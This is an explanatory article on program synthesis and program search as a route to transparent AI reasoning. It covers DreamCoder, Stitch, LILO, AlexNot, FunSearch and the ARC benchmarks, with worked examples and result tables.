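# Program synthesis and program search as a route to transparent general reasoning

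## What program synthesis is and what makes a program transparent

Program synthesis is the automatic production of computer programs that meet a specification, which states what the program should do. The specification may be a logical formula, a set of tests or a score to maximise, but very often it is just a few example inputs, each paired with the desired output. In their survey *Program Synthesis*, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) trace the idea to constructive mathematics in 1932. AI researchers have pursued it since the 1950s. Most people who have encountered program synthesis have done so in Microsoft Excel, whose FlashFill feature completes a column after the user types an example or two.

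Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but a person can learn very little from reading them about how the network will handle a new case. A program, by contrast, is text in a language with exact rules. Some researchers therefore hope that an AI that reasons by writing and running programs could be both general and open to inspection. How reasonable that hope is depends on how the programs are produced and what a person can do with them.

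### How a synthesizer works

A synthesizer needs a specification, a language to write programs in, a way to search that language for candidate programs, and a checker that tests them.

Early synthesis systems required a complete logical specification. A theorem prover proved that the specification could be met, and the system extracted a program from the proof, which made the program correct by construction. Gulwani and colleagues recount that a complete specification often proved as complicated as the program itself. Examples are much easier to give, but they rule out far fewer programs. Solar-Lezama (2018), in the MIT lecture notes *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, describes a user who wants the factorial function and gives one example, that 6 should return 720. Programs that multiply the input by 120, add 714 to it, or always return 720 also fit that example. When the specification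 is a few examples and the program must also be correct on new inputs, the task is called program induction.

The choice of language removes some of this ambiguity. A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of task. Solar-Lezama describes one for lists of numbers, with operations such as sorting, joining two lists, taking part of a list and running the program again on a shorter list. Suppose the only example turns the list 1 to 8 into 8 to 1. In a general language such as Python, infinitely many programs fit, including one that just prints the eight numbers. In the DSL, the shortest program that fits is the correct one, which sets the first element aside, reverses the rest and puts the first element at the end.

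Even a small language allows a great many programs. If there are b building blocks and a program strings together L of them, there are about b^L candidates. With 20 blocks and a length of 10, that is 20^10, or roughly 10^13. A computer that tests a million candidates a second would need about four months to try them all, and six and a half years at length 11. The count is rough, because the grammar forbids some combinations and many others compute the same thing (x + x and x × 2, for instance). Removing these shortens the search a lot, but the number of candidates still grows exponentially with length. If only 10 of the 20 blocks make sense at each position, the search takes under three hours at length 10, but about four months again at length 13.

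Practical synthesizers avoid trying every candidate. Some discard a partial program as soon as it duplicates another, and others reason about whole families of programs at once, much as algebra solves 4n = 28 without trying each number. Gulwani and colleagues report that by 2017 one such system, which looked for shorter versions of existing code, could cover a space of 10^79 programs. An expert implementation of MD5, a standard routine for computing a file's fingerprint, lay in a far larger space of 10^5943. Synthesizers can also try the most likely candidates first. *NARCISSUS* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) gets a handful of programs from a language model (a neural network trained on text and code) before the search starts, then favours candidates that resemble them. Library learning shortens the programs to be found by saving recurring pieces of solved programs as new building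 blocks.

The checker is the simplest part. When the specification is a set of examples, it runs the candidate on each input and compares the result with the output the user asked for. Hinnerichs and colleagues note that checking a candidate takes much less computation than finding one that passes, and the whole approach depends on that difference. When the specification covers all possible inputs, the checker can also supply new examples. In counterexample-guided synthesis, which Solar-Lezama also describes, the search looks for a program that works on a few inputs, then the checker looks for an input on which that program fails and adds it to the examples for the next round.

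### Choosing among programs that fit

A checker cannot choose between two programs that both pass. The standard way to choose comes from Bayes' rule in probability theory:

P(program | examples) ∝ P(program) × P(examples | program)

The first factor on the right, the prior, is how plausible the program was before anyone saw the examples. The second, the likelihood, is how probable the examples would be if the program were correct. If the examples contain no errors, the likelihood is zero for every program that contradicts them and the same for every program that fits, so the prior alone ranks the programs that fit. A common prior halves the probability with each extra bit of program length, which makes the shortest program that fits the most probable.

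Taking logarithms turns the same rule into a statement about length. The minimum description length (MDL) principle prefers the hypothesis H that minimizes the sum L(H) + L(D|H). In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald describes L(H) as the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D|H) as the number needed to write down the data with the help of that hypothesis. The second term is zero if a program explains all the data, but if it misses a few cases, the term includes the bits needed to list them.

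Suppose the examples are 2→4, 5→10, 7→14 and 11→22, and that each symbol takes 4 bits and each stored number takes 8. The rule "x + x" has three symbols, so it takes 12 bits. A table of the four pairs stores eight numbers, so it takes at least 64. Both reproduce the examples, but the table has no entry for a new input such as 9, for which the rule returns 18. Under the prior described above, the rule is at least 2^52 times as probable as the table. If the last example had been recorded wrongly as 11→23, the rule plus one stored exception would take about 28 bits, still fewer than the table. If 2→4 were the only example, "x + x" and "x × x" would both fit it at 12 bits each. The second example, 5→10, rules out "x × x".

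That tie points to a weakness, which is that the shortest program depends on the language. In a language with a single symbol for squaring, one example would have been enough to pick the wrong rule. For long data sequences the choice of general-purpose language hardly matters, because switching languages changes the length of the shortest description by no more than a constant. Grünwald notes that this guarantee offers little assurance for small samples, such as a handful of examples. Whoever designs the DSL therefore largely designs the prior as well. No program can find the shortest description of every possible data set, so practical systems use restricted languages or approximate searches.

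Chollet (2019) makes a deeper objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The shortest program that fits past data leaves out whatever that data did not require, and some of that might have been useful later. The paper's example has two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). A very short rule, "true if x is above 0", fits both but mislabels a new point at −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. But the short rule would have been right if the new point had been false, so the example hardly shows that longer programs generalize better. It does show that preferring short programs can lead to wrong predictions.

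### ARC puzzles, induction and transduction

Chollet's paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), the benchmark researchers have most often used to compare programs with networks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns each input grid into its output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the output for a new input, with the correct height and width and every cell correct. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the current format as grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten possible colours, typically three demonstration pairs, and two attempts per test input. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, only notions that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a solver cannot prepare the answers in advance.

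ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format of the older puzzles. Most of those needed one transformation, whereas the new ones combine several interacting rules, require steps that depend on earlier steps, or use symbols whose meaning the puzzle itself defines (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). Its designers also chose puzzles that resist brute-force program search, and kept only those that at least two members of the public had solved.

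Here is an invented puzzle in the same style, far easier than most. Digits stand for colours and 0 is black.

```
Demonstration 1    Demonstration 2    Demonstration 3

0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 1    1 1 1
0 2 0 -> 2 2 2     0 0 0 -> 0 0 0     0 0 0 -> 0 0 0
0 0 0    0 0 0     3 0 0    3 3 3     0 0 0    0 0 0

Test input

0 0 0 0
0 4 0 0
0 0 0 0
0 0 0 6
```

One way to solve it is to write down a rule, namely that a coloured cell spreads along its row:

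```
def transform(grid):
    result = []
    for row in grid:
        colour = max(row)
        result.append([colour] * len(row))
    return result
```

The checker runs this on the three demonstrations and it reproduces all of them. Run on the test input, it fills the second row with 4s and the fourth with 6s. This is induction: first find a function that explains the examples, then apply it. (Philosophers would call the first step abduction, and a mathematician's proof by induction is something else again.)

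The other way is to fill in the sixteen output cells directly from the demonstrations and the test input. A trained network can do this by predicting one cell after another, and it may well produce the same correct grid. This approach, called transduction, predicts the answer to a new input without first writing down a rule. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) built both kinds of solver from the same language model. The inductive one wrote many Python programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the demonstrations. Sometimes none did, so it was clear that the solver had failed. The transductive one wrote only the output grid, so it always gave an answer but no rule that could be tested against the demonstrations.

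A program that passes the check can still be wrong. Another program for the invented puzzle might look for the first coloured cell, fill its row and stop. It passes all three demonstrations, because each has only one coloured cell, but gets the test wrong. Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the sampled programs that fitted every demonstration gave a wrong test answer. Roughly half of these errors were on puzzles where most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would have removed them.

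### Senses of transparency

People can mean different things when they call a program transparent. Lipton (2016) distinguishes several of these meanings in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and two of them apply directly to programs.

The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the whole model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A person can easily do this for the six lines above with pencil and paper. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, but Lipton points out that human capacity is so limited that the possible answers differ by only a few orders of magnitude. No type of model is therefore transparent by nature, and a long list of rules or a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers who want simulatable models still have to keep them small, and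 *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes doing so by capping the depth of decision trees and searching for short formulas.

Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the computation needed to run it. A large decision tree may follow only a short path to make one prediction. Conversely, a program of a few lines may loop for billions of steps. Short programs score well under MDL, but they can still be impossible to execute by hand.

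In the weaker sense, which Lipton calls decomposability, a person can understand the parts because each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Most ordinary software aims at this. Nobody could work through a web browser by hand, but a programmer can open one function and say what it is for. A synthesized program may be simulatable without being decomposable. For example, a search may return a short formula that multiplies the input by a large unexplained constant, and a person could do the arithmetic correctly without knowing why it works. This makes it doubtful that synthesized programs fit the scheme in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey that treats every simulatable model as decomposable.

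A program is also transparent in the sense of being editable if a person can change one behaviour on purpose and foresee what else will change. Lipton touches on this when discussing decisions that people have a right to contest, where an explanation is useful only if the decision can be corrected when its grounds turn out to be false. In the puzzle program, anyone who reads the line with "max" can see that a row containing colours 2 and 5 would turn entirely into 5s, a case that no demonstration covers. If that is unwanted, one added condition can leave such rows unchanged, and rows with a single colour will clearly behave as before. Such editing requires that someone can see the code. Gulwani and colleagues note that some synthesizers present the program for debugging and reuse, while others, as with spreadsheet text, only use it to finish the job.

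Finally, people may be able to prove facts about a program's behaviour. Each output row above has as many cells as the input row, and its colour already occurs in that row. The program therefore never changes a grid's size or introduces a new colour, even on grids no one has tried. A computer can check such proofs, so they can cover programs too long for anyone to simulate. But a proof covers only the stated property. For example, the faulty program that stops after the first coloured cell also preserves size and adds no colours.

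The hope for program synthesis is that people can follow a system's reasoning by reading the program it runs. A program's text is the computation that produces its answer, whereas the reasons a neural network gives are a further output that may not match its computation. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) make the strong form of this claim for their own ARC solver, which contains no neural network and whose reasoning they call "100% human-readable". A more modest version builds on Chollet's (2019) distinction between the system that writes programs, where the intelligence lies, and the finished program, which only carries out a skill. In this version, the system that writes the program may be an opaque network, provided that a person can read, correct and test the program before anyone relies on it.

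## The case for learning a library of small readable programs

Kevin Ellis, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, have worked with many colleagues on the more modest version of this hope, in which a neural network helps find a program that a person can read. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) argue that becoming an expert largely means acquiring a language for thinking about a subject. Physicists have inner products, vector fields and inverse square laws, and artists have arcs, symmetries and perspectives. Each concept builds on earlier ones, as calculus builds on algebra. Experts can also sense which concepts a new problem calls for, a skill that is harder to put into words.

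Ellis and colleagues set out to give a machine both concepts and the skill to use them. They store the concepts as a library of short functions, each written in terms of earlier ones, and train a neural network to predict which functions a new task needs. They give several reasons for storing concepts as programs. A few examples are often enough to identify a function, a program tends to keep working on inputs unlike those examples, and a general-purpose language can express any computation. People can also read programs, as they do the equations of science and engineering.

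Program induction nevertheless had little influence on AI, which Ellis and colleagues blame on the amount of expert work it required. Someone had to design a DSL for each kind of task, and then usually a search method to suit that DSL. A DSL is hard to design well because a missing building block can put a task out of reach, while unnecessary ones slow every search. Their system, DreamCoder, starts with a small set of basic functions and builds the rest of the language from the tasks it solves.

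### How DreamCoder works

DreamCoder needs a collection of tasks from one domain, typically 100 to 200, each with a few examples. It looks for a library L and a set of programs that together make this product as large as possible:

P(L) × ∏ₓ max_ρ [ P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L) ]

Here x runs over the tasks and ρ over the possible programs for each task. P(x | ρ) is the likelihood from Bayes' rule, and P(ρ | L) is the prior, which now favours programs that are short when written with the library. P(L) favours small libraries. In terms of description length, the best library minimizes the total bits needed for the library and all the solutions. Without new functions, the solutions stay long. If every solution became a function, each could be written as a single call, but the library would be as long as all the solutions combined.

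No computer could try every combination of library and programs, so DreamCoder improves each in turn while holding the other fixed. It cycles through three phases loosely inspired by what happens to memories during sleep.

In the wake phase, DreamCoder searches for programs with the current library. One of its list tasks includes the examples [7 2 3] → [4 3 8] and [3 8] → [9 4]. A neural network, which Ellis and colleagues call the recognition model, estimates from the examples which library functions the solution is likely to contain. DreamCoder then runs candidate programs on the examples, starting with the most probable, until it reaches a time limit. For this task it finds a program that reverses the list and adds one to every element. It keeps up to five solutions per task. Because the network affects only the order of the candidates, a bad prediction cannot make a wrong program pass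 the check, but it can waste time and influence which passing programs DreamCoder finds before the limit.

In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for pieces that its solutions share. A shared piece is often hard to see in the text of the programs. Take the solutions to two simple tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number:

```
Solution 1:    f(list) = empty list, if list is empty
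                         otherwise (first + first), then f(rest)

Solution 2:    f(list) = empty list, if list is empty
                         otherwise (first - 1), then f(rest)

New function:  map(g, list) = empty list, if list is empty
                              otherwise g(first), then map(g, rest)
```

The solutions differ in the middle, so extracting a common stretch of text would capture little of what they share. DreamCoder therefore rewrites each solution in many equivalent ways. One rewriting turns the part that differs into an argument. What remains is the same in both solutions, and it is the function programmers call map. With it, the first solution becomes "map double over the list". Even with a limit on how far each rewriting may depart from the original, this example has about 10^14 of them, and listing them all would take centuries. DreamCoder stores them in a structure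 that keeps each shared part only once, which has about a million nodes and takes a few minutes to build. It then adds to its library the function that most improves the score, and repeats this until no addition helps.

The dreaming phase trains the recognition model, a neural network. One or two hundred tasks are too few to train it, so DreamCoder makes up more. It combines library functions at random, runs the resulting program on inputs from the real tasks and records the outputs, which gives a new task with a known solution. That solution may be roundabout, such as adding one and then subtracting it, so DreamCoder searches for the most probable program that solves the new task and trains the network to predict that program instead. Half of the training tasks are invented and half are real ones solved earlier. The invented tasks improve as the library grows. In a drawing domain, most early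 random programs drew simple line segments, while after 20 cycles they combined learned shapes into elaborate figures.

### How a new function changes the search

A small example shows why compression helps. Suppose a language has 20 building blocks, and the solutions to two tasks, each 10 steps long, contain the same five steps. Written out in both programs, those steps take up 10 places. As a function they take up five places for the definition and one for each call, or seven in all, so the function is worth adding. If the five steps had occurred in only one solution, the function would have taken up six places and saved five. (This leaves out smaller costs, such as those of arguments.)

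Each solution now has six steps, and the language has 21 building blocks. The number of candidate programs therefore falls by a factor of roughly 100,000, from 20^10 to 21^6 (about 86 million). At a million candidates a second, the search takes a minute and a half instead of four months.

But a task that has no use for the function still needs 10 steps, now chosen from 21 blocks, so its search takes about 60% longer. With 20 extra functions, the language would have 40 blocks, and a ten-step search would take about a thousand times as long as it did originally. Such a library would save time only if it shortened the program to eight steps or fewer. Useful functions save far more search time than they add, but a library of functions that no program calls only slows the search.

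The recognition model, a neural network, offsets much of this difficulty. Ellis and colleagues explain that the library makes the search shallower but broader, and that the network narrows it again. If the network reduces 40 blocks to 10 likely ones at each step, a six-step search covers only a million candidates. DreamCoder's readable library therefore depends heavily on a network that people cannot read.

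### What DreamCoder learned

DreamCoder's program for sorting a list shows how learned concepts build on one another. DreamCoder trained on 109 list tasks and added around 20 functions to its library. One of the first was filter, which keeps the elements that pass a test. DreamCoder used filter to define a function that finds the largest element of a list, then used that function to define one that finds the nth largest. Its sorting program takes the nth largest element for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. That program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under 10 minutes. Written in the original building blocks, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

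The five-call version is much easier to read if the reader knows what its functions do. Anyone working through it by hand must still follow four layers of definitions and do no less calculation than before. Library learning therefore makes a program easier to understand part by part, but improves its simulatability much less.

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains, of which five have simple success rates:

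| Domain | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 128 for practice, 108 for testing | 3.7% before learning, 79.6% after |
| Line drawings | 160, half kept for testing | Nearly 100% of test tasks |
| Block towers | 107, half kept for testing | Nearly 100% of test tasks |
| Physical laws and identities | 60 | 93% |
| Basic list programs, from minimal building blocks | 20 | 100% |

The figures in the last two rows count tasks that DreamCoder practised on, so they measure what it could express and find more than how it would handle new tasks. The text-editing test came from a 2017 competition for program synthesizers. Under the competition's limit of one hour and eight processors per problem, DreamCoder solved 84.3% of the problems, and the best entrant solved 82.4%. The entrants had a separate hand-made set of building blocks for each problem, while DreamCoder used one learned library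 for all of them. Specialized text-editing systems such as FlashFill already solved nearly all of the newer competition problems, so DreamCoder's advance was to work without the hand-made building blocks.

For the physics tasks, Ellis and colleagues took laws and identities from revision sheets for American school and medical entrance exams, and gave DreamCoder numerical examples of each. DreamCoder began with arithmetic and general list operations such as map. Within eight cycles it had functions for adding vectors and for computing their lengths and inner products. It also had a general pattern for inverse square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of the force between electric charges. This illustrates the whole idea well, since physicists group the two laws together for the same reason. But DreamCoder was far from discovering physics, because the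 data came from the equations themselves and each task supplied the quantities that the law relates, which Newton had to identify for himself.

Learning one domain typically took around a day on 20 to 100 processors. Once trained, DreamCoder solved test tasks in 54 seconds on average, with a median of 15. Learning the basic list programs took the most computation, about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time. DreamCoder began that experiment with only a few functions from the 1959 version of Lisp and a way to write functions that call themselves, and it reconstructed map, filter and much of the standard vocabulary of functional programming. Because this took so much computation, Ellis and colleagues conclude that learning everything from scratch is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and that future systems should start with richer libraries.

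Without the recognition model, or without new functions, DreamCoder solved fewer test tasks, and none of the alternatives solved more than 60% of the drawings or towers. It also did worse when it saved whole solutions as new functions without looking for shared pieces, which suggests that good compression matters and that having more functions is not enough. Runs with deeper libraries, in which functions build on more layers of earlier ones, also solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.79). This is weaker evidence, because both depth and the number of solved tasks increase during training.

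The same DreamCoder algorithm worked in all eight domains, but what it learned was less general. Each domain had its own tasks, its own starting functions and a network designed for its kind of input, and DreamCoder learned a separate library for each. Ellis and colleagues leave it to future work to build a library that spans domains. They acknowledge that much real-world data is far messier than theirs, and that common sense and natural language "will demand much more innovation".

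The evidence that people can read DreamCoder's libraries is mostly that the researchers recognised what was in them, such as polygons, circles and spirals in the drawing domain, or arches and staircases among the towers. DreamCoder's objective rewards short code and makes no reference to human concepts. Short code may often match those concepts, since people also name things that recur, but nothing guarantees it. However, *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a later project that also included Tenenbaum, describes DreamCoder's libraries as "not necessarily interpretable", because a reader needs to know both the domain and lambda calculus, the spare mathematical notation in which DreamCoder writes its functions.

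### Faster compression and functions with names

DreamCoder's abstraction phase becomes very slow on longer programs, because the number of ways to rewrite a program grows exponentially with its length. In *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022) introduced a much faster method called Stitch. It builds possible functions directly and checks where each would fit, instead of rewriting the programs until a shared piece appears.

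In one example, Stitch looks for a function that three short programs can share. In ordinary notation, the first program computes 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, the second computes 3 + 4 × (3 + x) for every x in a list, and the third computes 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)). Stitch starts with an empty function and fills it in step by step. At one point it has "3 + ?", where the question mark stands for a part not yet filled in. This fits four places, one in the first program, one in the third, and two in the second, which also contains 3 + x. Filling the gap with a multiplication gives the function 3 + a × b. This no longer fits 3 + x, but it covers more of the code in the other three places, and it is the best choice for these programs.

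Stitch is fast because filling in a gap can only reduce the number of places where a function fits. At each place, a function can save at most the size of the code there. The total size of the code at every place where "3 + ?" fits is therefore an upper limit on the savings from any function that starts this way. If Stitch already has a complete function that saves more than this limit, it can discard all the functions that start with "3 + ?" without examining them.

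On five of DreamCoder's domains, Stitch took tens of milliseconds to find a function. It was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression and used about a hundredth of the memory, even though it ran on one processor and DreamCoder on eight. Its libraries usually compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder's. Bowers and colleagues then tested Stitch on eight collections of 250 longer programs for technical drawings and block buildings, on which DreamCoder's method ran out of time. Stitch took between a fifth of a second and a minute, and it shortened new programs from the same domains by a factor of 2.6 to 11.6 on average.

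Stitch compares only the form of programs, not their meaning, so it cannot by itself detect that 2 × 8, 7 × 2 and a shift of the binary digits of 3 one place to the left all double a number. It also cannot find functions such as map that take another function as an argument. Bowers and colleagues showed that a short round of DreamCoder-style rewriting beforehand recovers many of these, in less than 2% of the computing time of the older method. But Stitch speeds up only the compression, and the search for programs still took up most of the computation.

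Grand and colleagues used a language model for that search. They observed that DreamCoder spends much of its time finding basic functions that any programmer already knows. Their system, LILO, gives a language model the current library, some solved tasks and an English description of the new task, then runs each program the model writes to see whether it works. LILO then runs a slower search, like DreamCoder's, to find expressions specific to the domain. Finally, Stitch compresses all the solutions quickly enough for LILO to rebuild the library from scratch in every round, so LILO can drop a poor function learned in an early round.

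At first the new functions made the language model worse at solving tasks. Stitch gives its functions labels such as fn_42, and Grand and colleagues suspected that programs full of these labels confused the model as much as deliberately obscured code would. They therefore had a language model look at examples of each function in use and write a name and description for it. In a text-editing domain, fn_42 matched any of the letters a, e, i, o and u, and the model named it vowel_regex (a regex, or regular expression, is a pattern that matches text). Other functions then used it, including one that replaces consonants. Finding the vowel pattern without a language model would have required searching about 12 million (26^5) combinations of letters. In all three domains they tested (text editing, questions about simple scenes, and line drawings), LILO solved more tasks than a version of DreamCoder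 that also used the English descriptions of the tasks.

The naming step makes the library far easier to read, and the improvement in LILO's results suggests that clear names help machines as well as people. But a name is a language model's summary of how a function has been used so far, and the checker does not test it. LILO's consonant functions, for example, define a consonant as anything that is not a vowel, which includes digits, spaces and capital letters, so the name is accurate only for lower-case words. A reader who trusts the name would miss this, but would probably notice it if the function were called fn_42 and they had to work out what it does.

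### Whether the functions are reused

A library helps only if later programs use it. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell et al., 2024) examined two systems in which language models build libraries for mathematics: TroVE, whose library holds Python helper functions, and LEGO-Prover, whose library holds lemmas for formal proofs. Neither system directly reused what it had learned, although both had outperformed versions of themselves without a library, which had seemed to show that the libraries worked.

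A library might still help indirectly, for instance if a model adapts an old function without calling it. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested for this and found that indirect reuse could not fully account for the gains either. The original comparisons had changed too much at once, so other differences could have produced the improvement. *Library Learning Doesn't* therefore recommends changing as little as possible in such comparisons and directly observing how a system uses its library, since accuracy alone is a poor guide. The study covers only two systems, whose language models are now several generations old, and it leaves open whether other models can learn functions and reuse them word for word.

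This criticism applies less to DreamCoder and Stitch, which add a function only if it shortens solutions they already have. Bowers and colleagues note that both discard functions that are useful for only one task. Every function in their libraries has therefore proved useful at least twice, although it may not be useful again. DreamCoder's sorting program is direct evidence of later reuse, because it calls a function that calls several earlier ones. Reuse is harder to establish for LILO. Its compression step works in the same way, but a language model writes many of the new programs and may not use the library. The higher number of tasks solved does not show how often the model calls the functions, and the harm done by unnamed functions shows only that the library's contents affect the model.

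### AlexNot: search without a neural network

AlexNot, the ARC solver by Case and Danger, uses no neural network. Like DreamCoder, it treats understanding as compression and looks for the programs that best compress the examples. It finds them by evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidate programs and favours the better ones. To decide what to try first, it uses pattern-matchers instead of DreamCoder's recognition model. These are ordinary code based on notions that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting and sameness. AlexNot produces a range of possible answers with approximate probabilities.

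AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger point out that this score is similar to that of the third-placed entry in the 2025 ARC Prize, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. Chollet and colleagues report that entry's score as 12.64%, but on a private set of puzzles. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because anyone can study the public set while building a solver. Even so, 13.33% is surprisingly good for a program with no neural network, since the puzzles were chosen to resist brute-force search.

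AlexNot is so fast that Case and Danger could run it alongside NVARC, the neural network system that won in 2025 with 24.03%. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The exact gain is uncertain because the scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but the result suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC misses. However, when the combined system takes its answer from NVARC, that answer does not come from a readable program. The scores are also modest by current standards. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in this year's contest, with a top score of 91.25%.

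To show that the method is not limited to grid puzzles, Case and Danger built a variant called AlexNot-ODE that looks for differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. It recovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business using sparse, noisy measurements taken over time. Such data is closer to what scientists work with than DreamCoder's physics tasks were, although someone still has to choose what to measure.

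Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept and write that they "do not think our field should return to pure-symbolic AI". They favour combining neural networks with readable programs, and sketch a future system that would include language models, DreamCoder's library learning and AlexNot's search.

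## The case for letting language models search through code

François Chollet, who created ARC, has also argued for combining neural networks with program search. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, observe that the two methods have opposite weaknesses. Neural networks need many examples of a task, while program search can manage with very few but slows down as the number of candidate programs grows exponentially. Chess players face the same growth when they think several moves ahead, so they use pattern recognition to pick a few promising lines and calculate only those. Chollet proposes using a network's fast, approximate judgements to narrow the search for programs in the same way.

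A neural network can help with program search in two ways. It can turn raw input, such as an image, into separate objects for a program to work on, or it can guide the search, as DreamCoder's recognition model does. A language model goes much further than guiding the search by writing whole programs, as in LILO, which can then be run to see which ones work.

Chollet also claimed that language models only retrieve memorised programs and fail at even slightly novel tasks, such as a simple letter-shifting cipher with an unusual shift. He was judging the models of 2024, and the claim describes later models poorly. The case for search does not depend on it, since even a strong model writes some faulty code. In 2025 Chollet and Knoop founded a research lab, Ndea, to pursue the combination. Ndea's *February 2026 Podcast Recap* (2026), a summary of eight conversations with program synthesis researchers,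 describes the main difficulty as making the right parts of the program space searchable at all, more than searching faster.

### The evolutionary loop in FunSearch

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, was an early and influential test of this division of labour. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied it to problems where finding a good solution is hard but scoring one is easy. One example is online bin packing, where items of various sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The goal is to use as few bins as possible.

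The user gives FunSearch a scoring function and a skeleton, which is a program with one part left open. For bin packing, the skeleton keeps track of the bins and feeds in the items. The open part is a short function, the heuristic, that gives each bin a priority, and the skeleton puts the item into the bin with the highest priority. FunSearch changes only the heuristic. This restricts what it can discover, but the language model does not have to keep rewriting routine code, where any mistake would break the whole program.

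FunSearch stores its programs in ten separate populations, called islands. In each round it picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code. It writes them into a prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, and adds the first line of version 2. The language model then completes version 2, which tends to combine or extend the first two. The checker runs the new program on every test input, with limits on time and memory. FunSearch discards programs that crash or give invalid output, and stores the others with their scores on the same island.

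A single population of programs can get stuck when every small change to its best programs makes them worse. Splitting the programs into separate populations, called islands, makes this less likely because different approaches can evolve on each. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test. It draws from group i with probability

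P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the group's overall score. The number T controls how strongly the draw favours the best group. It starts at 0.1 and falls towards zero as the island gains 30,000 programs, then returns to 0.1. Each island therefore alternates between trying a wider range of programs and concentrating on its best ones.

### One cycle on a small packing task

Suppose each bin holds 10 units and there are two test sequences: 4, 7, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 7, 3, 5. The skeleton opens a new bin only when an item fits in no open bin, and it breaks ties by choosing the oldest bin. The prompt contains two standard heuristics, and the third function below is an invented example of what a language model might write next. "Space" is the room left in a bin.

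```
def heuristic_v0(item, space):      # first fit: oldest bin with room
    return 0

def heuristic_v1(item, space):      # best fit: fullest bin with room
    return -(space - item)

def heuristic_v2(item, space):      # the new program
    left = space - item
    if left == 0:
        return 100
    return left
```

The new program prefers a bin that the item fills exactly, and otherwise the bin with the most room. On the first test sequence it differs from best fit at the third item:

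| Item | Best fit (version 1) | New program (version 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | opens bin A, 6 left | opens bin A, 6 left |
| 7 | opens bin B, 3 left | opens bin B, 3 left |
| 2 | bin B, 1 left | bin A, 4 left |
| 3 | bin A, 3 left | bin B, full |
| 4 | opens bin C | bin A, full |

Best fit leaves a gap of 1 in bin B that no item can fill, so it uses three bins, while the new program uses two. On the second sequence, first fit uses three bins, and best fit and the new program use two each. If the score is minus the average number of bins, first fit scores −3, best fit −2.5 and the new program −2. With T at 0.1, the new program gets e^5, or about 148, times the weight of best fit, so FunSearch would choose the new program's group in more than 99% of the next draws.

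The new program does worse than best fit on some sequences. On the sequence 4, 7, 2, 6, it puts the 2 into bin A, so the 6 needs a third bin, whereas best fit needs only two. If the user had included this sequence as a third test, the new program and best fit would have tied.

### What FunSearch found

Several of the heuristics that FunSearch discovered follow a similar strategy to the invented one. They put an item into a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise leave a larger gap that later items can use. In one set of benchmarks the smallest possible item had size 20, and best fit sometimes left gaps of 18 or 19. The results below give the number of extra bins, as a percentage of a theoretical minimum:

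| Test data | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 100,000 items, different sizes | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

FunSearch evolved the heuristic in the first two rows on sequences of 120 items, and its advantage grew on longer sequences. It evolved the heuristic in the last row on sequences of 5,000 items. Both heuristics therefore captured something general about their kind of data, although all the data were simulated.

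The best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in an n-dimensional grid, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only for up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, the largest cap set found before FunSearch had 496 of the grid's 6,561 points. FunSearch evolved a function that gives each point a priority. A fixed program then added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line, and produced a cap set of 512 points.

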